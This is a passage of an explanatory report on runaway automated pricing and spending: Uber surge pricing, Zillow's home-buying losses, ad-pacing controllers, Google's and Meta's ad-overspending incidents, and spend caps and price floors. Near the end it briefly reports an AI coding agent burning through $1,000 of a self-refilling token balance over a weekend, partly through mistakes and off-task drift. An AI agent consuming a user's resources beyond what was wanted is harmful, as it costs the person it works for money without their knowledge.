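The economic argument for surge pricing is that a low fare is useless to someone who cannot find a car. View from the Wing's *Uber Agrees to End Surge Pricing During NY Emergencies*, a travel blog post, makes this case against the New York agreement. Drivers will work past the end of a shift, or leave a warm house in a snowstorm, if fares are higher. Higher fares also discourage some people from requesting a ride, which leaves more cars for others. The post blames taxi shortages at peak demand on regulated fares, which cannot adjust in this way.

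This argument is convincing for a snowstorm, when many people can postpone a trip and drivers can decide whether the roads are safe. It is weaker for an attack. A surge that lasts an hour may end before distant drivers arrive, and some drivers will not enter a dangerous area at any price. Riders who cannot afford the fare drop out, and they may need the ride more than those who pay it.

The company can also pay for the incentive itself. When Uber made rides free in Sydney, any payment to the drivers had to come from the company. Doing this in every emergency could keep the incentive for drivers without charging people who are trying to escape, although high prices would no longer reduce demand. Refunds are a poorer substitute because they only reach people who accepted the high fare, and not someone who saw $216 on the screen and started walking.

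### Zillow's forecasts

When an emergency occurred, Uber's pricing formula had no information that it was happening, though any passer-by could have supplied it. Zillow needed to know what houses would sell for several months later, and nobody could have known that for certain.

Zillow is an American property website best known for its automatic estimates of home values. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, which bought houses directly from their owners, renovated them and resold them. A forecasting model guided the prices. On a call with investors, Zillow Group (2021) explained that the plan depended on predicting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow wanted to be a "market maker", earning a small margin on many sales without betting on whether prices would rise or fall. It aimed to keep its average result per house within 200 basis points (2 percentage points) of breaking even.

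The results were far outside that range. In the second quarter of 2021, house prices rose faster than the model had predicted, and Zillow made 5.76%. For the fourth quarter, it expected to lose between 5% and 7%. Meanwhile, it had started buying houses much faster. Zillow told investors that it bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). That is about 105 purchases a day. The balance sheet in a Zillow Group filing shows that the value of its unsold houses rose from $491 million at the end of 2020 to $3.76 billion nine months later.

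On 17 October 2021, news emerged that Zillow was pausing new offers on houses for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage, but it soon became clear that it had also overpaid, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported. On 2 November it announced that it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its staff. Zillow Group (2021) reported a write-down of about $304 million, because it had bought houses in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. The whole housing division lost $422 million before tax that quarter, though some news reports gave the write-down as the business's loss.

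Zillow still had houses to buy after it paused new offers. It owned about 9,800 and had contracts to buy another 8,200, according to RISMedia (2021), which cites the Wall Street Journal. Zillow expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million, mainly on the houses it still had to buy, and to spend $175 million to $230 million on closure costs. With the write-down, these losses and costs total between $719 million and $799 million. The write-down and the expected further losses on houses average about $30,000 for each house Zillow owned or had agreed to buy.

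### Why the errors did not cancel out

A company that buys thousands of houses might expect its mistakes to average out. If the typical error is $20,000 a house and each error is independent of the others, the typical error in the average over 10,000 houses is only

**$20,000 ÷ √10,000 = $200**

Zillow's errors were correlated. When the whole market slows, the model overestimates nearly every house at once, so buying more houses multiplies the loss instead of averaging out the errors. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 houses for roughly $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each. At that price, a forecast that is 6% too high costs $24,000 a house, or about $232 million over the 9,680 houses it bought in the third quarter.

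Independent errors can also cause losses, because owners choose which offers to accept. Suppose a company uses a model to value 1,000 houses, each worth $400,000. It offers $420,000 for half of them and $380,000 for the other half, so the model's average error is zero. If 16% of owners accept the high offers and 4% accept the low ones, the company buys 80 houses at $420,000 and 20 at $380,000, overpaying by an average of $12,000 per house. Economists call this adverse selection, where the better-informed side of a deal tends to accept only terms that favour it. An owner may know about a damp cellar or a noisy neighbour that the buyer doesn't.

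The example uses Zillow's actual acceptance rate. Rich Barton, its chief executive, said only about 10% of serious sellers who asked for an offer went on to sell to the company. Value the Markets' *Zillow share price down 20% as Q3 results disappoint* reports that a co-founder of Opendoor, Zillow's main competitor, blamed adverse selection for the losses. The co-founder had an interest in making Zillow look careless. Zillow's published results also do not separate losses from adverse selection from those caused by the market-wide forecasting error.

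Neither effect requires a feedback loop like the one between the two booksellers. Companies of this kind bought only 1.6% of homes sold in the United States that quarter, according to *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021), so Zillow's own buying can hardly have driven national prices. Their share reached 10.8% in Phoenix, where an effect on local prices is more plausible.

### How much the managers were to blame

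Barton attributed the closure to unpredictable prices. He told investors that Zillow could have called the pandemic and its aftermath freak events and adjusted the model, but that it would be naive to assume similar shocks wouldn't happen again. This is a fair account of why the forecasts failed, but it does not explain why Zillow bought so many houses while they were failing.

The second-quarter profit of 5.76% should have been a warning. It was nearly three times the permitted deviation, and it showed that the model could miss by that much in either direction. Yet purchases rose from about 3,800 that quarter to 9,680 in the next. The earlier figure comes from Value the Markets, which gives a lower third-quarter count of around 8,000, but purchases at least doubled on either count. Zillow called the 200-basis-point range a guardrail in a shareholder letter quoted by WRAL TechWire, but in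 practice the range was a target, because buying did not slow when results fell outside it.

Managers had reason to expand quickly because they believed the business would make steady profits only at a large scale. Value the Markets also cites a Bloomberg report that Zillow had changed its algorithms to make higher offers. If so, some of the overpayment was deliberate. Allen Parker, the finance chief, admitted that the company had overestimated how quickly it could expand its operations. Houses waiting for renovation took longer to sell, which left more time for prices to move away from the forecast.

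By contrast, Redfin, a property company with a smaller home-buying business, planned to buy fewer homes wherever it had limited capacity to renovate them, its chief executive, Glenn Kelman, said, according to RealTrends (2021). He expected lower margins in the fourth quarter but still an average gross profit on each home. His forecast was not impartial, but it suggests that heavy losses were not inevitable in that market.

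If Zillow had kept buying houses at its second-quarter pace, it would have bought about 5,900 fewer in the third quarter. At a loss of roughly $30,000 per house, it would have lost about $176 million less, even with the same inaccurate model.

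## Automated ad buying: how a day's budget disappears in hours

Zillow's losses built up over months, but online advertising software can multiply an advertiser's spending within minutes, and a fault can use up a day's budget before anyone is awake. Pacing is the part of an ad system that decides how fast to spend a budget over the day. Without it, a campaign would enter every auction it could from midnight onwards and might have no money left by the time the advertiser's customers went shopping.

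### How pacing works

Pacing starts with a forecast of traffic. Chen (2025), in *A Practical Guide to Budget Pacing Algorithms in Digital Advertising*, takes a campaign with $100 to spend in a day and divides the day into 96 slots of 15 minutes. The software predicts how many ad requests, or chances to show an advertisement, will arrive in each slot. It then shares out the budget in proportion:

**target for a slot = daily budget × requests expected in the slot ÷ requests expected all day**

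A slot with 2% of the day's expected traffic gets $2. During the day, the software compares actual spending with the target, sometimes as often as once a minute, and changes the bid. A simple form of the adjustment is

**new bid = old bid × [1 + K × (1 − actual spending ÷ target spending)]**

K, which engineers call the gain, sets how strongly the software reacts to an error. The table applies the formula to an invented day, with K = 0.5, six periods instead of 96, and a starting bid of $1 a click.

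| Period | Target | Bid | Actual spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midnight to 4 a.m. | $5 | $1.00 | $4 |
| 4 a.m. to 8 a.m. | $10 | $1.10 | $12 |
| 8 a.m. to noon | $20 | $0.99 | $24 |
| Noon to 4 p.m. | $25 | $0.89 | $25 |
| 4 p.m. to 8 p.m. | $25 | $0.89 | $20 |
| 8 p.m. to midnight | $15 | $0.98 | $15 |

Before 4 a.m. the campaign spends 20% less than its target, so the bid rises by 10%. It then overspends by 20% in each of the next two periods, and the bid falls by 10% each time. By noon the campaign has spent $5 more than planned, but a slow early evening brings it back on schedule, and it ends the day having spent exactly $100. The controller Chen describes also uses the sum of past errors and how quickly the error is changing.

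Software can also slow spending by entering fewer auctions at the same bid. *Real Time Bid Optimization with Smooth Budget Delivery in Online Advertising* (2013) describes a system that sets the share of ad requests a campaign bids on in each time slot. Spending is proportional to the number of requests, the share the campaign bids on and the share of those bids it wins. A campaign that enters half the auctions and spends twice its target can therefore return to its target by entering a quarter of them. This controls spending more directly than changing the bid, which may have no effect or a very large effect on the number of auctions won. Chen recommends it as a safeguard for when spending data arrive late or the bidding software is unstable.

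### How pacing goes wrong

Late data can make pacing software spend faster when it should slow down. An advertiser that pays by the click owes money only when someone clicks, which may happen some time after the ad appears, and the system may record the click later still. Suppose a campaign has spent its full $10 target, but the system has recorded only $5 worth of clicks. With K = 0.5, the formula raises the bid by 25%, and it may do so several times before the missing clicks are recorded.

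How strongly a pacing controller reacts to spending errors also matters. *Feedback Control for Small Budget Pacing* (Apparaju, Niu and Qi, 2025) describes tests of new controllers on live campaigns at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. The campaigns had small budgets and large audiences, a combination in which a slight change in the bid can cause a big change in spending. The first version made larger corrections for larger errors. Spending surged ahead of the target, collapsed and then recovered, and the average gap between actual and target spending was 88% larger than under Snap's existing system.

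The researchers then tried to steady the controller's corrections by giving it an average of the last 20 spending readings. This made the gap 173% larger than under the existing system, because the controller was reacting to old information. Smaller corrections worked better and cut the gap by 13% on campaigns that were already running steadily. But they took nearly half a day to steady a campaign that was starting up, because a controller that keeps spending smooth on an ordinary day is slow to respond to a sudden change.

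Even a well-tuned controller cannot correct a bad schedule, as Chen points out, because it only follows the target it receives. If a faulty forecast put nearly all of the day's traffic before 3 a.m., the controller would try to spend nearly all of the budget by 3 a.m. A check that compared spending with the target would miss the error because the two would match.

### When every campaign bids at once

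A fault in one campaign's pacing wastes one budget. When the same fault strikes thousands of campaigns, they also drive up one another's prices.

Suppose 100 advertisers each spend $100 a day on a site that shows a million ads a day. Together they pay $10,000, so the CPM (the price per thousand showings) is $10, and each advertiser gets 10,000 showings. Only 50,000 of the day's showings fall between 1 a.m. and 4 a.m. If a fault makes every campaign spend its whole budget in those three hours, the CPM rises to $200. Each advertiser stays within its budget but gets only 500 showings.

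In auctions where the winner pays just enough to beat the next-highest bid, a single campaign with an inflated bid may still pay an ordinary price. But it pays more if the next bidder's software has also inflated its bid. As prices rise, some campaigns lose auctions and fall behind their spending schedules, and their pacing software can respond by bidding even higher. This feedback loop resembles the one between the two booksellers, but it ends when budgets run out or bids reach a maximum.

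### Google's yellow rectangle

User error can cause a runaway order even when the software has no fault. On 4 December 2018, a trainee at Google who was learning to use the company's ad-buying system went further than the exercise intended and submitted a real order. For about 45 minutes, a blank yellow rectangle appeared on a huge number of websites and apps in the United States and Australia. Nobody at Google noticed during that time, according to *Google mistakenly floods internet with dummy ads*, a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times.

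The order offered more than $25 per thousand showings for space that normally sold for $2 to $4. *Multimillion-Dollar Oops!*, from the trade news site AdExchanger, reported a price of more than $20 per thousand. Both figures may be right, since the first is what the trainee offered and the second is what publishers saw the ad paying. The high bid increased the loss by raising the price of each showing and by winning auctions that an ordinary bid would have lost. Hourly ad spending at Mediavine, a company that manages advertising for websites, rose 840% above its usual level.

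Google would not comment on the total cost. AdExchanger confirmed at least $1.6 million, and its sources thought the total might exceed $10 million, based on how many publishers they knew had shown the ad. The Financial Times also reported $10 million, citing one person in the industry. Over 45 minutes, these estimates work out to roughly $36,000 and $222,000 a minute. The lower estimate comes from actual sales figures for only part of the market, while the higher one covers more of the market but is largely guesswork. BBC's *Google trainee puts up dummy advert by mistake* describes the $10 million as fees and clean-up costs, a detail missing from the Financial Times text.

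None of these reports mentions a budget for the campaign. At the lower estimate, the campaign spent about $590 a second, so a $1,000 budget would have run out in under two seconds if spending was counted without delay. The order went through the buying account of The Iconic, an Australian online fashion shop that Google said was not to blame. The training exercise therefore used an account that could spend real money.

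Publishers noticed the fault long before it ended, because yellow squares were covering their pages and their income had jumped. They suspected malware or a beginner's mistake, and worried about whether anyone would pay them. Google promised to pay them and said it would add safeguards.

### Meta's Sunday morning

On the morning of Sunday 23 April 2023, advertisers on Facebook found that most or all of their daily budgets had already been spent. Meta reported on its status page, reproduced in Value Added Resource's *Facebook Ads Glitch Sends Brands Into Panic* (2023), that the problem began at 1 a.m. Pacific time (4 a.m. in New York). AdExchanger's *More Than A Bug?* reports that advertisers' complaints pointed to an earlier start, at about 2 a.m. in New York. Meta paused ads on its Audience Network, which places them in other companies' apps and websites, while it dealt with the problem.

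Alex Gorlick, the head of a marketing agency, found that a client's account had used 90% of its daily budget by 9 a.m. He saw the same pattern across all his clients, who were paying roughly three times the usual amount to win a customer. CNBC (2023) also obtained data from Varos and Proxima, two firms that track advertising for online shops. CPM at least doubled for about 36% of the more than 3,000 companies that used Varos, and another third saw smaller but significant increases. Proxima reported that 108 companies had spent their "entire day's budget in the first few hours of the day".

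The Varos figures are the best measurement of the incident, but they do not cover all of Facebook's advertisers, who number roughly 3 million according to an estimate quoted by Silicon Republic. Varos served online shops and firms that sell directly to consumers, which tend to run the kind of sales campaign in which the fault occurred. The share of advertisers whose prices doubled may therefore have been much lower across Facebook than among Varos's customers.

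Both firms' data are consistent with many advertisers spending at once and driving up prices. Brandon Biancalani, who ran paid advertising at the agency Modifly, told Digiday that much of his clients' spending took place within an hour or two, and that this raised CPMs "because it happened across the board for everyone" (Digiday's *Buyers, marketers call FB glitch that spiked CPMs, cratered performance ‘Groundhog Day’*). The effect reversed later in the day, after many companies had switched off their campaigns, and some larger brands advertised successfully because they had so little competition.

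A higher CPM explains only part of the damage. If the price of showing an ad doubles and viewers are as likely to buy as before, the cost of winning a customer also doubles. For that cost to triple, as it did for Gorlick's clients, each ad shown must also bring in a third fewer customers, which could easily happen when ads run before dawn.

One online shop's $13,000 budget ran out in three hours without producing results, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Search Engine Land's *Meta starts refunding advertisers for overspending glitch*. That is about $4,300 an hour, eight times the rate of a campaign paced evenly over a full day. Another business's sales were 85% lower than on the previous Sunday. When a budget runs out early, the advertiser pays for useless showings and then has no ads running while its customers are shopping.

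### What broke at Meta

Meta never published a full explanation. It first described a technical issue with ad delivery, then told Gizmodo that the issue had caused "some miscalibration" in campaigns aimed at certain kinds of sale, which made them spend faster (*Facebook’s Ad System Went Nuts and Ripped Off Customers*). Meta's sales representatives told advertisers that a tool called web-to-app optimization had caused part of the problem, according to AdExchanger's *This Is What Caused Meta’s Overspending Glitch*.

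Outside specialists disagreed about the cause. Mobile Dev Memo's *Meta’s ad spend glitch and the risks of marketing automation* suggests that a measurement or modelling error may have made Meta's software overestimate the value of each ad impression. Rishabh Jain thought the fault was in pacing or in a setting for automated shopping campaigns.

Overestimating how often an ad leads to a sale would explain much of this rapid spending. Ad software commonly calculates a bid by multiplying what the advertiser will pay for a result by the probability that showing the ad once will produce it, as Apparaju and colleagues describe. Suppose a shop will pay $20 for a sale, and one showing in 1,000 leads to one. The correct bid is two cents, or $20 per thousand showings. If the software wrongly estimates one sale in 100 showings, it bids 20 cents, or $200 per thousand. By its own estimate, it is still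 paying $20 per sale, so the mistake becomes visible only when the expected sales don't arrive.

Many advertisers relied on a cost cap, a limit on the average price of a result such as a sale, to control spending. They set their daily budgets far above what they expected to spend, sometimes 10 to 20 times higher, so that a sudden rush of customers would not exhaust them. The cap kept ordinary spending low because ads could win few customers at the permitted price. AdExchanger reported that the cost caps stopped working on 23 April, which left the high daily budgets as the main limit.

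Pacing can make such a failure sudden. In one design that Chen describes, the software calculates a pacing bid, which would spend the budget on schedule, and the highest bid that respects the cost cap. It submits the lower of the two. If a shop has a $10,000 budget but normally spends $100, its campaign is always far behind schedule, so the pacing bid keeps rising while the cost cap holds down the submitted bid. Under the simple formula with K = 0.5, spending 1% of the target raises the pacing bid by almost half at each adjustment, or about 56-fold after ten, unless the software limits it. If the cost cap then fails, the software submits this inflated bid to the auction. Meta's design is not public, so this is only one way the failure could have happened.

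### Harm inside the daily budget

AdExchanger's *How Meta Has (Or Hasn’t) Responded To A Major Account Overspend Error* describes the owner of a small business selling homemade clothes who typically spent $50 to $150 on ads on a Sunday and rarely as much as $1,000 on any day. She had set her daily budget at $10,000 in case an influencer mentioned her clothes. On 23 April her account spent $12,500, and she thought the traffic it bought wasn't worth even $100.

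Meta's rules at the time allowed spending of up to 125% of a daily budget, so $12,500 was exactly the maximum for a $10,000 budget. Another advertiser, who had a $50,000 budget but usually spent $2,000 to $3,000 on a Sunday, had spent $60,000 by 9 a.m. That was 120% of the budget and at least 20 times the usual amount. Others reported spending two to four times their daily budgets, while Meta said it had no evidence of spending beyond the 25% margin. Even if Meta was right, the limit did very little to protect advertisers like the first two, whose spending stayed within it.

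Proxima, however, told CNBC that companies using cost caps had avoided the fault entirely. Both claims could be true if the caps failed only in certain campaigns, and AdExchanger reported that the trouble seemed to affect accounts using the web-to-app tool. Proxima's data covered only 108 companies, and perhaps few of them used the tool.

Estimates of the total damage are much less reliable than these individual figures. AdExchanger first cited tens of millions of dollars, then wrote two weeks later that the total was "likely even hundreds of millions". Neither estimate comes from Meta or from a published calculation.

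### Valentine's Day 2024

The third incident involved Advantage+ shopping campaigns, an automated product that Meta launched worldwide in the autumn of 2022. An advertiser supplies the pictures and text, chooses a goal and sets a budget, and Meta's software does most of the rest. It became popular because it often worked. Aniruddha Mishra of the agency Node Media told The Verge that most of the agency's clients were spending 50% to 70% of their advertising budgets on it. A fault in one product could therefore affect most of a company's advertising.

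On 14 February 2024, RC Williams, co-founder of the agency 1-800-D2C, checked two clients' campaigns and found that they had spent about 75% of their daily budgets within a couple of hours. The cost per thousand showings (CPM), normally below $28, had reached about $250, and the ads had earned almost nothing, he said in The Verge's *Meta’s ‘set it and forget it’ AI ad tools are misfiring* (2024). A $1,000 budget buys almost 36,000 showings at a CPM of $28, but only 4,000 at $250.

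When Williams looked, a quarter of the money was unspent, so neither client had reached its daily limit. The AI Incident Database nevertheless describes advertisers exceeding their daily budgets. This may refer to the following weeks, when Williams said Advantage+ overspent and ignored his cost caps many times. The consultant Barry Hott also wrote, in a template complaint for advertisers seeking refunds, that their campaigns "seemed to ignore" cost caps. The template appears in Search Engine Land's *Meta apologizes after ad error causes campaigns to overspend by ‘thousands’*, an undated article that seems to concern the same outage.

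Meta's statements about the tool were not entirely consistent. Williams said the company acknowledged a platform bug on 14 February and apologised, but didn't explain what had happened. Another advertiser, Adriel Darvish, said Meta's representatives told him they knew of no glitch. In April a spokesperson told The Verge that the ad system was "working as expected for the vast majority of advertisers", and that Meta had recently fixed a few technical issues. Both claims could be true, because a fault that ruined campaigns for 1% of 3 million advertisers would affect 30,000 businesses while the system worked as expected for the other 99%.

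Williams stopped using Advantage+ in early April and went back to setting up campaigns by hand, which took his firm about 10 to 20 minutes longer.

### Later failures

In Marketing Brew's *‘It can crush our business’* (2024), Ashvin Melwani, co-founder of the supplement company Obvi, said that in March 2024 the hourly spending of three campaigns nearly quadrupled late in the day and took him $9,200 over budget. Pacing software normally spends faster towards midnight if it has fallen behind, but that alone should not push a campaign over budget. A few weeks later, a campaign that usually spent about $280 an hour spent $6,000 in one hour.

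These accounts come from buyers who have to explain bad results to clients or investors, which gives them a reason to blame the platform. David Herrmann, a freelance buyer, estimated that a fault in June might have cost his clients $300,000 to $400,000, but Marketing Brew could not verify the figure. Meta denied that bugs had become more common and said it had reduced disruptions from the previous year. Its status page listed at least a dozen disruptions between late May and mid-September, four of them major.

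Early-morning overspending has also returned. In AdExchanger's undated article *Meta’s Ad Platform Is Going Haywire In Time For The Holidays Again*, advertisers describe campaigns that spent their whole daily budget, and sometimes 150% of it or more, in the first hour of the day, often between 1 a.m. and 2 a.m. These events seem to have happened after April 2023, because Meta's limit on daily spending had risen from 125% of the budget that month to between 150% and 200%. With a 200% limit, the clothing seller with the $10,000 budget could have lost $20,000 without Meta breaking its own rules.

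Prices fell this time. Three advertisers that normally paid a CPM of $30 to $60 were paying around $10, for traffic that produced few sales. At that price a budget buys three to six times as many showings as usual, so an advertiser that watched only the CPM would have thought it was getting a bargain.

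## Spend caps and price bounds: what they stop and where they leak

The clothing seller who lost $12,500 to Meta's malfunction in April 2023 had a spend cap, but she had set it far too high for her business. A cap is still the simplest protection against runaway spending, because it works even when nobody has noticed a problem.

A hard cap stops spending at the limit, while a soft cap only sends a warning or lets the system exceed the limit by a stated margin. If a warning is sent at 2 a.m. and the owner reads it at nine, overspending can continue for seven hours. Advertising platforms usually combine a soft daily limit with a harder weekly or monthly one.

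A limit enforced by a separate system, such as the marketplace or the bank, can still work when the program it restrains fails. RepricerExpress was supposed to keep prices at or above each seller's minimum, but that minimum was a setting in the same software that sent out the 1p prices.

### One purchase, a day, a month

A cap on a single purchase, such as a maximum bid per click, limits the size of each payment but not the number of payments. At $2 a click, 10,000 worthless clicks cost $20,000. A daily cap limits each day's loss but resets the next day, so $100 a day can become $36,500 over a year. A lifetime cap limits the total loss, but someone has to raise it each time a successful campaign needs to continue beyond it.

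Google's daily and monthly limits are two times and 30.4 times the average daily budget. Meta used to allow 25% more than the daily budget on any one day. Jon Loomer's *Increased Budget Flexibility*, a post on an advertising trainer's website, reproduces a message in which Meta raised this to 75%, with a weekly limit of seven times the daily budget. Meta's *Ad Set Budget Sharing*, a page for developers updated in October 2025, also gives the 75% figure and describes an option that raises spending further. An ad set is a group of advertisements with its own budget, and the option lets ad sets in one campaign share up to 20% of their budgets. For an ad set with a $10 budget, the maximum in a day is then

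**($10 + $2) × 1.75 = $21**

Apple's *Manage budgets* allows spending above the daily budget and gives no maximum for a single day, but it limits monthly spending to 30.4 times the daily budget. The table shows what each platform's rules permit for a daily budget of $100.

| Platform | Most in one day | Most over a longer period |
|---|---|---|
| Google | $200 for most campaigns | $3,040 a month |
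| Meta | $175, or $210 with budget sharing | $700 a week, or $840 with budget sharing |
| OpenAI | $200 | $700 a week |
| Apple | No stated maximum | $3,040 a month |

A fault that spent the maximum every day would reach OpenAI's weekly limit in three and a half days, Meta's weekly limit in four, and Google's monthly limit in just over 15. The weekly limits stop a persistent fault sooner but let it start again the following week, and the totals over a month are about the same.

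Google sets no daily limit for campaigns that pay for conversions (sales or other results) instead of clicks. In principle, such a campaign could spend its entire $3,040 in a day. Worthless clicks would cost it nothing, but a broken sales counter like the furniture shop's, which recorded every visit as a purchase, could be very expensive.

Changing a budget can also loosen the limit. In Google's example, an advertiser sets a budget of $10 a day on 1 September and raises it to $20 on the 16th. Because the campaign can spend up to $20 a day in the first 15 days, it may already have used the whole original monthly limit of $300. From the 16th, Google allows another $300 (15 × $20), regardless of earlier spending. The month can therefore cost $600, when the advertiser presumably expects to spend about $450. Software that edits budgets often could restart the count many times, even if each change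 was small.

OpenAI bases each day's limit on the highest budget active at any point that day. If someone enters $1,000 instead of $100 at noon on a Wednesday and corrects it a minute later, that day's limit remains $2,000. But OpenAI also recalculates the weekly limit from the latest change, so spending for the remaining three and a half days is capped at $350, even though the daily limit alone would allow more.

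### When the count arrives late

A large ad platform runs on many servers, all spending from the same budgets. Each needs to know how much the others have spent, and that total takes time to collect. Until the servers learn that a campaign has reached its cap, they keep showing its ads. At a steady rate of spending, the overshoot can reach

**overshoot = rate of spending × delay in counting**

If a campaign spends $200 a minute and the spending total checked against its cap is ten minutes out of date, the campaign can exceed the cap by $2,000. This amount doesn't depend on the size of the cap, so the overshoot is 4% of a $50,000 cap but 400% of a $500 cap.

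Engineers could allow for the delay by stopping the campaign when the count is $2,000 short of the cap. That works at the usual rate, but if a fault increases spending to $2,000 a minute, the uncounted spending reaches $20,000 and the allowance covers only a tenth of it. Late counting is therefore most expensive when spending is out of control. The Google trainee's yellow rectangle cost about $590 a second at the lower estimate. With a count five minutes old, the campaign would have spent roughly $177,000 beyond even a $1,000 cap.

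Ad companies call spending of this kind overdelivery, although Google also uses the word for the permitted doubling of a daily budget. *Using Kafka Streams API for Predictive Budgeting*, a post by Pinterest engineers on the website of Confluent, which sells data-processing software, gives a simplified example. An advertiser with a $100 budget pays ten cents each time its ad appears, so 1,000 showings should exhaust the budget. Because the system counts each showing five minutes late, the ad appears 1,100 times and the platform gives away the last 100. Faster counting cuts the excess to ten showings.

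Speed alone does not help when the advertiser pays by the click. A second advertiser in the example has $100 and pays $2 a click, which should buy 50 clicks, but it gets 60. When the budget runs out, ads that the system has already placed on people's screens can still attract clicks. Pinterest's solution was to estimate the cost of those ads in advance and call it inflight spend:

**inflight spend = price × chance that the user sees the ad × chance that the user then clicks**

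The system adds this up for all recently placed ads and stops placing more when actual spending plus inflight spend exceeds the budget. Suppose the second advertiser has spent $90 and has 240 ads outstanding. If half of them appear on screen and 5% of those attract a click, they should cost 240 × $2 × 0.5 × 0.05, or $12. The expected total is $102, so the system stops placing more ads.

Pinterest's engineers wanted updates to reach more than 1,000 machines in under ten seconds. The engineers report that overdelivery fell significantly but give no percentage. The method also relies on past click rates. If a fault or a sudden trend makes people click five times as often, those 240 ads will cost $60.

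A stricter method would make each server reserve money before spending it, so that no server could spend money another had already used. But if 1,000 servers shared a $100 budget equally, each would hold only ten cents, and none could pay for a $2 click even though the budget was unspent.

Overdelivery is worse for platforms that charge only when a customer buys something, because the purchase may come long after the click. The delivery company DoorDash charges its advertisers this way. *Smart Fast Finish* (Garg, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports that campaigns by DoorDash's large advertisers overspent their targets by about 11.5% in the last week of May 2024 and by nearly 25% in the first week of June. To prevent underspending, the software stopped pacing in the last hours of the day and spent the remaining budget as quickly as possible. This contributed to the overspending by raising the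 rate of spending just before the budget ran out, when late charges did the most harm.

The researchers delayed this final rush for campaigns with a history of overspending. They used the formula

**start of rush = earliest start + D × √(overspend ratio − minimum ratio)**

The overspend ratio is past spending divided by the target, and D is a constant set so that the worst overspenders start their rush at the latest permitted time. With the paper's example settings, a campaign that usually overspends by 3% starts its rush at 8:24 p.m., one that overspends by 25% starts at about 10:02 p.m., and one that overspends by 50% starts at 10:48 p.m. The software also moved into the rush gradually.

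This correction created a feedback loop. A later start reduced overspending, but the better record then led to an earlier start, and overspending returned. The engineers broke the loop by letting the start time move only later, except when it was completely recalculated at set intervals. In a one-week test that split each campaign's budget between the old and new systems, average overdelivery fell from 7.0% to 4.7%. Garg and colleagues caution that statistical significance is hard to reach with so few advertisers. Even if the improvement is real, more than half of the overdelivery remained.

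### Did Meta exceed its own margin?

Some advertisers said Meta had spent two to four times their daily budgets in April 2023. Late counting could in principle explain this. Meta said it had no evidence of exceeding budgets by more than the permitted 25%, and suggested to Gizmodo that this margin might explain some of the complaints on Twitter.

The few precise figures favour Meta, since spending for the clothing seller and the advertiser with the $50,000 budget stayed within the margin. Some of the larger multiples may compare spending with an advertiser's usual or intended spending, not with the budget in the account. By that measure, the clothing seller could have said that Meta took more than 80 times what she usually spent on a Sunday.

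But Meta made its statement within about two days of the incident, and having no evidence of an excess doesn't mean it had checked every account. Only Meta has the records that could settle the question. Most accounts probably stayed within 125%, though a few may not have.

The answer matters less than the attention it received suggests. AdExchanger pointed out that if the daily budgets had failed but the cost caps had held, hardly anyone would have suffered, because the cost caps normally kept spending low.

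### A limit that Google aims to respect

In October 2026, Google began letting advertisers cap the percentage of a campaign's budget spent outside Google's own search pages, for example on its Display Network of other companies' websites and apps. An advertiser with an average daily budget of $1,000 can limit Display to 5%, or $50 a day. *Google Ads lets advertisers cap Display spend, on a best-effort basis* (Rijo, 2026) quotes Google's help page as saying that its tools "will aim to keep spend on those channels within that limit". Only a 0% cap rules out spending there altogether.

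The percentage applies to the budget, not to actual spending. Nordqvist (2026), in *Google Ads gives marketers a way to limit spending on secondary channels*, describes a 10% limit on a $200 budget, which allows $20. If the campaign spends only $100 that day, the allowance is still $20, so a channel the advertiser thought it had limited to 10% can take 20% of the spending. When several campaigns share a budget, the percentage applies to the shared total, so one campaign could presumably use most of the allowance.

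The cap is also off by default. Every channel starts as high priority, and an advertiser must mark a channel as low priority before capping it, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google Ads lets advertisers limit Display and partner spend by percentage*. The cap is useful for steering money towards better advertising, but it is weak protection against a fault because Google gives no figure for how far spending may exceed the cap.

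### A prepaid balance that refills itself

A prepaid balance is normally one of the firmest caps, since a program cannot spend money that is not there. Automatic refilling removes this protection. *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Branden Jenkins, chief executive of the software company Maxio, found that his AI coding agent had spent $1,000 over a weekend. AI companies charge by the token, a small unit of text, and Jenkins paid from a prepaid balance that refilled with another $1,000 from his card whenever it ran out.

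The $1,000 setting determined only the size of each payment, although it looked like a spending limit. An agent that used $250 an hour would empty the balance every four hours. Over an unattended 48-hour weekend, it would trigger 12 refills and spend $12,000. A limit on the number of refills, or on the card itself, would cap total spending.

Maxio limited many of its employees, who had to ask for approval once they reached their limits, but Jenkins had no limit. He blamed some of the waste on the agent's mistakes and some on conversations that had drifted away from what he wanted, so a working cap would have cut off useful work along with the waste. His loss was small, and he noticed it himself. A budget also doesn't stop spending unless it is enforced. Lichtenberg mentions reports that Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months.

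### Price floors and ceilings

A seller can lose money on a bad price even when its software spends nothing. A price floor limits the loss on each sale, and a price ceiling stops prices from rising beyond what customers can afford.

A sensible floor covers everything the sale costs. Suppose a board game costs a shop £8, postage is £2 and the marketplace takes 15% of the price. The shop breaks even at

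**(£8 + £2) ÷ (1 − 0.15) = £11.76**

If the supplier later raises its price to £11 and nobody updates the floor, the seller can lose £3 on every game even though the repricer never goes below the floor. A floor also does not limit the number of sales, so 1,600 orders in an hour at that loss would cost the seller £4,800.

A $200 ceiling on bordeebook's price for the fly book would have stopped the escalation without either seller knowing the other's pricing rule. Bordeebook's price would have risen from $134.97 to $171.20 after one cycle and to $200 after the next, and profnath's would then have stayed at $199.66.

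Default settings can defeat both kinds of bound. If the software treats a blank ceiling as "no limit", the least attentive sellers have no protection. A single default for a whole catalogue is little better. A £1 floor would have prevented Kiddymania's 1p prices but would still have let the shop sell a £100 costume for £1. A floor based on each product's cost would follow the product's value, provided the cost records were right.

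The opposite mistake is a bound that forces a bad price, as the $49.95 ceiling did at 6pm.com. Software can catch many such errors by checking, before it accepts a new setting, that the floor is above the cost and the ceiling is above the floor. For a clearance sale, a person could override the check for named products.

Advertising budgets have hidden defaults too. A Google search campaign could send unused search budget to the Display Network, according to *Google Ads Search campaigns lose 50% Display budget split in February 2027* (Rijo, 2026). Google set the allocation at 50% in its own systems, where advertisers could not see it and so could not easily question it. Meta's programming interface for creating campaigns has a safer design. Since version 24, it returns an error if a program sets budgets for individual ad sets without stating whether budget sharing is on or off, although the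 programmer may still choose the wrong setting.

### The right number in the wrong unit

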